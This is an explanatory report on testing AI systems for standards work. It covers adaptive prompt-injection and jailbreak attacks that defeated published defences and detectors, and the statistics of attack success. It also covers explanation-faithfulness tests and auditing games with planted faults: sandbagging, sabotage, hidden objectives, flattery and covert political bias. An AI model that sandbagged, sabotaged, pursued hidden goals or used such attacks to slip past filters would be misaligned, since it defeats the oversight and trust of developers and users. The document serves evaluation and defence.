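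Sources also define "prompt injection" differently. The European draft prEN 18282 counts any crafted instruction that an attacker gives the system directly as "direct prompt injection", which includes most jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party against the user's wishes. A requirement to "resist prompt injection" could therefore include or exclude jailbreaks, so drafters should specify who is attacking whom.

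### What the European documents leave open

ETSI's finished standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Developers must also test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment. The standard doesn't specify an attack method, metric, budget or pass mark, so a company could claim to comply whether it tried twenty old jailbreaks in an afternoon or hired a red team (people who attack a system at its owner's request) for a month. It recommends, but doesn't require, independent testers and a new round of testing after a major update.

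ETSI left the details of assessment to a companion document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI (2026) has also announced a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary. The standard carries no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, despite the "EN" in its number.

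prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15(5) of the Act, the paragraph on cybersecurity. It went to Enquiry in May 2026, and the German institute DIN took comments until 15 July. For data poisoning and several other kinds of attack, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. It covers threats specific to generative models, including language models, in a single clause of less than two pages.

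The testing chapter of prEN 18282 has headings for the attacker's assumed knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria cover systems as different as a CV screener and a medical device in less than a page, which leaves little room for numerical pass marks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". This suits altered photographs, but a test plan built on it would miss the many jailbreaks that are long passages of ordinary prose.

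### The forbidden outcome and the attacker

A tester has to know exactly what counts as a successful attack. For an agent, this can often be an event that a program can check, such as a payment to an account the user never approved. For a model that only writes text, the standard needs to describe how much detail is too much, with examples that do and don't cross that threshold. The term "harmful content" is too imprecise, since two scorers can disagree about the same vague paragraph on explosives.

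The threat model then specifies the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues use three levels. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients. At the next level, the attacker can send inputs and see the model's numerical scores for its possible outputs. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the final output. If a developer publishes the weights, the tester has to assume white-box access and can't count filters that run only on the developer's servers as part of the defence.

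The attacker's budget covers attempts, time, computing power and skill. It matters because attacks differ enormously in how many attempts they need. GCG, a common automated attack, uses 256,000 queries to produce one string of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read). If a service allowed each account 100 queries a day, an attack needing that many would take seven years with one account but less than three days with a thousand. A limit on queries, which ETSI gives as an example of a control, is therefore only as effective as the checks on who can open an account. The stated budget should include the number of accounts the attacker has as well as the number of queries each may send.

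### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The least expensive test is to replay a fixed list of known attacks. It is repeatable and good for checking whether a new release has reintroduced an old vulnerability. But it is a poor measure of security, because a developer can train the model on the list or tune a filter to it.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, attacking each with a method chosen for that defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In each automated method, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, observes the system's response, scores that response and uses the score to propose a better attack. In the reinforcement-learning version, the program is a language model whose weights are updated using the scores. The search version keeps the best candidates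 and uses a language model to vary them.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
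| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether text distracts a model from a dummy task. The attackers got past it every time and made the model do their task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy. Fixed attacks had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Based on those figures, a buyer with a 5% limit on attack success would have approved all three.

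The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A developer could fairly object that customers face attackers with smaller budgets. Nasr and colleagues answer that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken with a day's work on rented processors. They are right about a defence sold as a solution, but a standard for products still needs to measure the effort required, because a defence that takes a day's computing to break is better than one that can be broken with a copied sentence.

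People found attacks that the programs missed. The same researchers ran an online contest in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants, because there were hundreds of them and only one program, but it shows that an agent shouldn't pass just because an automated search finds no successful attack. Vassilev cites another 2025 study, by Zou and colleagues, that found near-perfect success for prompt-based attacks on agents.

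These figures describe defences and models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a fixed list of attacks can give reassuring results for any generation of models, so a standard should require adaptive attacks by people and programs, and require that testers receive a description of the defences. Fixed lists can still serve as a quick check between releases.

### Who scores the result

Testers often have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded, because nobody can read tens of thousands of answers. Its mistakes change the result, most of all when successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and the scoring model recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. It reports 90 real successes and 198 false ones, so the published rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true one. If the testers know both error rates, they can correct for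 them:

> true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (recognition rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. The correction works only if the error rates come from the same kind of material as the test. An adaptive attack breaks this condition because its search keeps the highest-scoring answers, and so collects ones that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Nasr and colleagues warn that scoring models can be unreliable for this reason, and checked every attack by hand to make sure it wasn't exploiting the scorer.

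Hand-checking the reported successes removes false ones but doesn't find successes that the scorer missed. To find those, the testers also have to read a random sample of the recorded failures. If the scorer misses half of all successes, the highest true success rate consistent with a test that reports none is twice what it would be if the scorer missed nothing.

### From attempts to a rate

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1% per attempt, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. More generally, when n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n.

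Attackers try more than once, so a 1% limit can still leave them likely to succeed. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.051%. By the rule of thumb, testers need about 5,850 attempts without a success to show this. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 9,250 in total to support the same claim.

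This arithmetic treats attempts as independent, but in practice they aren't. If the 300 failures came from ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and the wording makes little difference, the testers have in effect made ten attempts, and the upper limit is 26%. Attackers also learn from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and they can reuse any attack that works.

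An average can also hide where the weakness is. Suppose two agents both have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt. The first has the same 1% risk on every task. The second resists every attack on 99 tasks out of 100 and fails every time on the remaining one. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on a random task beats the first agent 63% of the time and the second 1% of the time. An attacker who can choose the task can beat the second agent every time.

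A better unit is the campaign, meaning everything one attacker does against one task within the budget. If 60 campaigns of 100 attempts each all fail, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is about 5% per campaign. That takes 6,000 attempts, roughly as many as before, but testers no longer have to assume that attempts within a campaign are independent. They still need tasks drawn at random from the product's real uses, and attackers as capable as those in the threat model.

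A clause for an imaginary email assistant that can make payments might then read as follows, with invented figures:

> (1) This requirement applies to release 3.1 of the assistant, with the filters and permissions shipped with it. (2) The assistant shall not pay an account that the user has not approved (3) when an outsider can send the user email. The outsider knows how the defences work but sees only the assistant's replies. (4) The measure is the number of campaigns in which such a payment occurs. (5) Testers who did not build the assistant shall run one campaign on each of 60 randomly drawn tasks. Each campaign shall use both people and an automated adaptive attack, with at most 100 attempts and two working days. An attempt succeeds if the payment log shows a payment to an unapproved account. (6) The assistant passes if no campaign succeeds. (7) The testers shall keep every attempt and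 reply, the payment log and the software version for five years.

This clause is strict enough that an assistant against which only 2% of campaigns succeed, well under the 5% limit, would still fail the test 70% of the time. If the drafter allows one successful campaign in 93, the same assistant fails 56% of the time, and the buyer gets the same assurance. The report should also give the share of campaigns that succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that a buyer with a different threat model can use the results.

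To test a small classifier's robustness to data poisoning, testers can plant altered records in a copy of the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Retraining a large language model for this test costs too much. ETSI instead requires developers to document how they obtained public training data and recommends recording the address and the date, so that they can check whether a poisoned source was in the data. Testing robustness to poisoned documents in a collection that the model searches while working is easier, because testers can plant one without retraining the model.

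### Bringing the success rate down

Many developers screen a model's inputs with one classifier and its outputs with another, and the user gets a standard refusal if either flags the text. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but an adaptive attacker searches for text that passes both. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, including combinations of detectors, though they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

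Filters also refuse harmless requests. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. If its filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other requests, it stops 90 attacks and refuses about 5,000 harmless requests. The injections that got past the detectors in the 2025 study often looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real office notes. A standard that limits the attack success rate therefore has to limit false refusals too, measured on a set of harmless requests that includes some that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, such as a chemistry teacher's questions.

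Detectors need different amounts of computation. Most of those in the study are small language classifiers, which need much less computation than the model they protect. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run. This roughly doubles the computation for each task.

Three of the defences in the table trained the model on known attacks, which adds no computation per answer but gave almost no protection. The researchers saw the same pattern here as in image classifiers, where training on attacks helped only when the developer searched for new ones during training. That search is slow for text because the automated attacks are slow and unreliable.

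Some designs restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the invoice, read the amount, ask the user to approve". A second model reads the invoice but can return only the amount, as a number. An ordinary program carries out the plan and refuses any step that isn't in it. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a payment, however persuasive, because the model that reads the invoice has no way to start one. The hidden text can still make that model report the wrong amount, so the user still needs to approve the payment.

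An agent that must fix its plan in advance is less useful because it can't follow a legitimate instruction it finds on the way, such as an email from the user's manager asking for a different report. Testers can measure this loss by comparing the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the restriction. An assessor can partly check security by listing the tools and data sources and examining every route from untrusted text to an action. Five tools and three sources give only 15 pairs to examine. ETSI's standard already requires a similar restriction, limiting an agent's permissions on other systems to what its function needs.

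### NIST's impossibility proof

In June 2026 NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* announced that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If that is true, no test can certify a model as unbreakable. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

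In the preprint, Vassilev starts from an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. A policy blocks infinitely many of them, since putting a harmless sentence in front of a blocked prompt gives another blocked prompt. A "checker" is any procedure that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

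A program could search all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement about some prompt, and then output that prompt. Only the part that stores n grows with n, and an n of one million takes just 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 100,000 bits, its total length is about a tenth of n. If the checker accepted the statement, the program would output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker never accepts any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

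Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but doesn't explain how this follows. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without computing that length. By the paper's definition, the prompts in the theorem are ones that the policy already "deems unacceptable and blocks". No prompt would get past a system that refused them all, so a general impossibility result would also need a condition that the system remains useful.

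A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test them all. He is right, since a million tokens is about four million characters, and even an alphabet of ten characters would allow more than 10^4,000,000 different prompts. But this argument is about resources and does not depend on Gödel's work. Also, in one of the proof's two cases, the checker fails to accept a statement that is false, which is not a mistake.

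The preprint therefore gives weaker support than NIST's announcement suggests for the claim that there will always be a prompt that defeats the rules. The claim may well be true of any useful general-purpose model, and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence for it. Either way, a drafter should not accept "immune to jailbreaking" as a property that can be certified.

Tests remain useful because neither theorem establishes how common dangerous prompts are or how hard they are to find. Vassilev himself notes that the proof does not give attackers a method, and that prompts that worked against an old policy may fail against an updated one. NIST recommends red-teaming constantly, updating guardrails continuously, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Standards for burglary-resistant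 safes already apply a similar idea by rating a safe on how many minutes it resists specified tools.

Such a result goes out of date as attackers improve and the product changes, so one test before release isn't enough. To keep results current, a standard could use ETSI's (2026) method for continuous conformity assessment, TS 104 008. The standard should also cover how quickly the defender responds, because a fast response can make an attack unprofitable even if it works. Suppose it costs €9,000 to find a working attack on the email assistant, and each victim yields €500. The attacker breaks even at the eighteenth victim. If the operator notices and blocks the attack after ten, the attacker has lost €4,000.

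## Testing whether an explanation of a model's output is correct

In a standard, "interpretability" can mean documentation for users, an explanation of one decision, or an account of the model's internal mechanism. Documentation describes what the system is for, how accurate it is and when people shouldn't rely on it. An explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as refusing a loan. A mechanistic account describes the steps inside the model that lead from input to output. An assessor can check documentation against test records. Explanations and mechanistic accounts need tests of faithfulness, meaning how closely they match what caused the output, because a false explanation can be as convincing as a true one.

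### What the existing texts require

Article 13 of the AI Act mainly requires documentation. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, the known circumstances that could affect them, and human oversight measures. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable". Under Article 86, as summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing, people seriously harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

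TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025, has the widest coverage. It catalogues explanation methods and gives guidance on choosing among them. Its stated scope is to describe and guide, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark.

Its vocabulary also allows unfaithful explanations. The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which only has to give sufficient grounds for it, and counts both as explanations. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the applicant's debts would also have been sufficient grounds. "Your debts are too high" is then a valid justification, even though the debts played no part in the decision. A clause on faithfulness should therefore require a rationale.

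NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to requiring correctness. It proposes that a system should give reasons, that its users should understand them, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and that the system should operate only within its limits. It calls the third property "explanation accuracy" and separates it from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can make the right decision and still give the wrong reason for it. The report notes that metrics for explanation accuracy were still in development and, like Article 13, sets no numerical test.

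### Removing the inputs marked as important

The most common explanations of single decisions are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used tool, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP treats the inputs as players in a game and divides the output among them using a rule from game theory. For images, a saliency map colours each pixel by its contribution.

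To test an attribution, the tester removes the inputs it ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.90, and replacing the top three inputs with average values lowers it to 0.40. Replacing any three inputs might lower the score as much, so the tester repeats the test with random sets of three. If those lower the score to 0.80 on average, the top three inputs have five times the effect of three chosen at random.

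The test can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same output. If a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has no fixed address, and an applicant has both problems, removing only one doesn't change the refusal. The tester therefore has to remove inputs in groups as well as one at a time.

Removal also creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. A photograph with black squares over the important pixels may change a model's output simply because it is unusual, and a loan record with averaged values may describe an 18-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Phillips and colleagues describe a remedy by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the pixels, retrained the model on the altered images and then measured its accuracy. But the retrained model may rely on different inputs from the original. If the data contain income in both euros and dollars, and the original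 model used only the euros, a retrained model can use the dollars with no loss of accuracy, so a correct attribution would fail the test. Retraining is more useful for comparing attribution methods than for judging the explanation of one product's decision.

### Randomising the model

Another test replaces some or all of the model's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model learned. A saliency map could fail this test by tracing the outlines of objects, which look convincing but are the same whatever the weights. Sixt and colleagues, whose work Phillips and colleagues summarise, randomised the middle layers of image classifiers. They also compared maps from models trained on real labels with maps from models trained on random labels.

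Randomising a model's weights can only rule out explanations, because one that changes with the weights may still be wrong. A standard should therefore use this test as a first check that takes little compute. It should specify how to measure the similarity between explanations before and after randomisation, and the maximum similarity allowed.

A dishonest developer can defeat attribution tools. Slack and colleagues built a wrapper that returns a classifier's own outputs on real data but behaves differently on the slightly altered copies that tools like LIME generate. The tool then explains the behaviour on the copies, and a biased model appears fair. An explanation can also be wrong even when it matches nearly all of a model's decisions, since rules based on postcode could reproduce the decisions of a model that actually uses ethnicity. An assessor therefore needs to choose the test inputs,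 keep them from the developer and inspect the code around the model.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Tests of a mechanistic account change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The score is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". With invented figures, the test has three steps:

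1. On the clean sentence, the score is 4.0.
2. On a corrupted sentence, in which "Anna" replaces the second "John", nothing shows whether Mary or John gets the apple. The score is 0.5.
3. The tester runs the corrupted sentence again, but gives one component the activations it had in the clean run. The score rises to 3.3.

> recovered effect = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 80%

The component evidently carries information that matters for the answer. But another component might also recover 80% on its own, so the figure isn't this component's share of the total effect. The reverse swap, which puts the component's corrupted activations into the clean run, can give a very different figure. If the score falls only from 4.0 to 3.6, the model has lost 0.4 of the 3.5-point gap, or 11%, perhaps because other components supply the same information. A report should give both percentages and the raw scores,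 because a small gap between the two runs inflates the percentages. If the corrupted sentence had scored 3.5, a rise of just 0.2 would count as 40%.

The choice of corrupted input decides what the test measures. For example, replacing "Mary" with a random name would test how the model picks out the right name from all names, instead of how it tells two people apart. A standard therefore has to specify the pairs of inputs. Swapping avoids one problem with removal, because each component receives values that it produces on some input. But swapping combines values from two runs, and the model may never produce that combination by itself.

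### Tracing a circuit and checking it against a known one

Circuit tracing extends the method from one component to the whole route from input to output. The researcher scores every connection between components by its effect, keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and replaces the activations passing through the rest with those from the corrupted run. If the circuit still produces the model's behaviour, it is a candidate explanation of that behaviour. The formula above gives the circuit's faithfulness.

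A circuit that contains the whole model is 100% faithful but explains nothing. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore measures faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Measuring every connection's effect exactly requires a separate run of the model for each connection, so most of the methods it compares use gradients to estimate all the effects from a few runs.

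Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so Mueller and colleagues trained a model to complete the Mary and John sentences through a circuit they had fixed in advance. They measured how reliably each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best gradient method scored 0.81, and ranking connections at random scored 0.44. Exact swapping, which the gradient methods are supposed to approximate, scored 0.28. This may be partly because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also changes one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

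A method that did well on the known circuit didn't necessarily do well on ordinary models. For those, the researchers measured the distance between each circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match and random circuits score about 0.7. One gradient method was second best on the known circuit, at 0.78, but its distance on the small model GPT-2 was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for three related methods.

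Mueller and colleagues also found that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the components that help the model answer correctly, and others want every component with a strong effect, whether it helps or hurts. A circuit that leaves out the components working against the right answer can outperform the model it is meant to explain. On the name task with Gemma-2, a small Google model, one method's circuits scored an average of 320% across circuit sizes when judged by how much they helped, where 100% matches the full model. A standard should measure how closely a circuit matches the full model, because an investigator also wants to know about the components that hurt performance.

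Four teams entered ten methods in the benchmark's follow-up contest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods improved the circuits, as did discarding connections whose effect was positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. But a good result on one model or task didn't always carry over to another. On the same task, a method that traces whole paths had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, another small model. The entry that discarded unstable connections matched the best earlier results on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

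A developer should therefore have to test the method on the model it is selling. This may be hard, because the benchmark's largest model has 8 billion parameters and its tasks are as simple as two-digit sums. Some of the methods were already too slow or needed too much memory on the larger models in the benchmark.

### Sparse autoencoders

A circuit made of raw components can be hard to interpret, because one component often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. It is trained to rebuild the original activations accurately while using few features. One much-studied example has about 65,000 features for a single layer of Gemma-2. People or another language model then label the features based on the texts that activate them. Researchers can trace circuits through these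 features instead of raw components.

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly. Suppose the score in the name example is 4.0 with the original activations, 0.5 with the layer's information removed and 3.0 with the rebuilt activations. The features then account for (3.0 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 71%, of the effect. Any explanation written in terms of features leaves out whatever produces the other 29%, however clear their labels are. A report that uses an autoencoder should state this loss for the behaviour being explained, because the average error over all text can be small even when the error on a rare but important task is large.

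*MIB* includes a stricter test of whether features represent a concept. For example, a researcher might claim that certain features store whether a sum needs a carried one. The test gives the model 17 + 25, which needs one, but sets those features to the values they have for 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows how often such swaps produced the predicted output on Gemma-2, averaged over the layers.

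| What the researcher swapped | Position of the answer, colour questions | Position of the answer, science questions | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the concept | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 63% | 66% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51% | 54% | 64% |
| All activations at that point | 44% | 43% | 48% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. The best-performing method, distributed alignment search, had an advantage because its developers specify which concept to find and train it to do well on this test. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't use it that way. An autoencoder produces features without anyone specifying a concept first, which is the main reason to keep using one.

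For the carried one, every method did no better than chance on Gemma-2, and the best method reached 65% on Llama-3.1, in its best layer. The models may not carry ones, or they may store the information in a form that the methods can't detect, so a failed test doesn't prove the explanation false. The researchers also left out every example that the model got wrong, so even a high score is no evidence about how the model makes mistakes, which an accident investigator would want to know.

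*SAEBench* (2025) compares autoencoders using a set of indirect measures. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the features most associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this makes a classifier for that category less accurate without affecting classifiers for other categories. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures and found serious faults in two.

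Five runs of targeted probe perturbation on the same autoencoder, at one common setting, gave an average score of 0.094. Two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart. At another setting, the score fell as training went on, so an untrained autoencoder would have scored higher than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal, another measure, had the same fault. On Chanin's artificial data, which had 16,384 known features, this second measure could even give worse scores to autoencoders that had recovered the features better.

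The other measures were steadier but poor at separating similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and only seven of 34 scores could distinguish the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measure only how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations. Different scores gave broadly the same ranking of very dissimilar autoencoders, with a correlation of 0.44, but the correlation fell to 0.08 for similar ones. The most reliable measure uses 113 datasets, while an older version uses five, so more test data could plausibly improve the others. Until they improve, a standard shouldn't set a minimum SAEBench score, but it can require the developer to publish the scores and their variation over repeated runs.

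### Whether people can predict the model

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. The standard human test measures whether people predict the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, and predict what would happen if the input changed in a stated way. The test should use new cases, because an explanation of a refusal usually reveals that the model refused.

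In an invented example, three groups of 100 people predict the loan model's decisions. Each person sees 20 new applications, half of them approvals, so always guessing the same answer would score only 50%. People without an explanation are right 62% of the time, and people with the real explanation 70%. If individual results have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the margin of error on this difference is about 3.3 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The third group gets a plausible false explanation and is right 69% of the time, so the false explanation would also pass a test that compared it only with no explanation. The real explanation helped people, perhaps by drawing their attention to debts, but there is no sign that its correctness made any difference.

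More detail doesn't always make an explanation more useful. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could sometimes follow a model's predictions of house prices more closely when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because of information overload. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues on agents trained by trial and error, people did best with two kinds of explanation together. The right amount of detail depends on the reader and the task, so a standard should name the intended readers and require testers to recruit participants from among them.

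Some studies instead ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, or measure how well people perform a task with its help, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. These measures are useful to product designers but are poor evidence of faithfulness, because a persuasive false explanation can score well. ISO/IEC's draft lists confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion as concerns. A language model's written reasoning can mislead readers in the same way.

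SAEBench includes an automated version of the prediction test. One language model writes a label for a feature, and another uses the label to predict whether the feature will activate on new text. The much-studied Gemma-2 autoencoder scored 0.839 on average in Chanin's five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The automated test is more repeatable than recruiting people and far cheaper, but it tests whether a label is useful to a language model. Chanin also could not check the test against known features, because his artificial data contained no text to label.

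### Requiring models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should use models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points system. The explanation is the computation, so it can't be unfaithful. A judge or an applicant could find a mistake by working through a case by hand. This is a strong argument given how unreliable the tests of explanations are, and using such models would spare an assessor most of the work described above.

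Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, and so make more wrong decisions, which harm people even when they can see how the decisions were made. Phillips and colleagues record her view that in many cases a readable model loses no accuracy. Her view is more convincing for loans or bail, where each input is already a meaningful fact, than for X-rays, where a decision tree built on single pixels would be unreadable. Nobody can follow a tree with 10,000 branches either. A readable model can also be unfair, for instance by giving points for a postcode, but an assessor can see that it does this.

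A standard can settle this case by case. It can require the developer of a high-stakes system to train a readable model on the same data and report both accuracies, and allow the opaque model only if it is more accurate by a stated margin. If the opaque loan model were right in 8,560 of 10,000 cases and a points system in 8,510 (again, invented figures), the developer would have to argue that 50 more correct decisions justify losing an explanation that anyone can check. Developers who prefer the opaque model have little reason to build a good readable one, so the assessor should also be allowed to submit a readable model.

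## Testing whether interpretability tools help an auditor find faults

Nobody can replace a large language model with a points system, so its assessors need another way to judge interpretability tools. Testers can plant a fault in a model, have auditors who don't know what it is search for it with the tools, and measure how often they find it and how long they take. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism. Because the testers know what the fault is, they don't give credit for a persuasive but false explanation.

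### Auditing games

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the scoring system used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched for the objective and three found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the test, because they already know the answer.

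Testers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. If a standard gives auditors the model but not the training data, they therefore lose one of their two best tools. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

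A fair test needs sound models as well as faulty ones, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used three sound models and two that sandbagged, meaning they scored below their real ability on tests. The researchers set the rule for winning in advance. The auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each sound model, with evidence that a referee could follow.

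The auditors had 160 person-hours and correctly classified one of the five models. They suspected all three sound models, and the only model they considered fit for release was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, whereas random guessing would average 2.5.

Anthropic's test of its own audit went much better than the sandbagging game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, which probably explains much of the difference.

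Without the human auditor, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged sabotage in the transcripts, but it left the evidence against the other two out of its overall summaries, and those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. A standard should therefore require a person to read the highest-scoring transcripts and not accept an average score as the result of an audit.

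### Larger sets of planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. The agent could chat with the model in every audit, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

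| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model that writes openings of texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that helps the agent get the audited model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
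| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Five tools that read or change activations, taken together, raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

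Even a tool that finds the right evidence may not help the auditor. Sparse autoencoders found features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Agents also ignored good tools or followed false leads from noisy ones. A standard should therefore compare whole audits with and without the tool, because a tool's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it helps the auditor.

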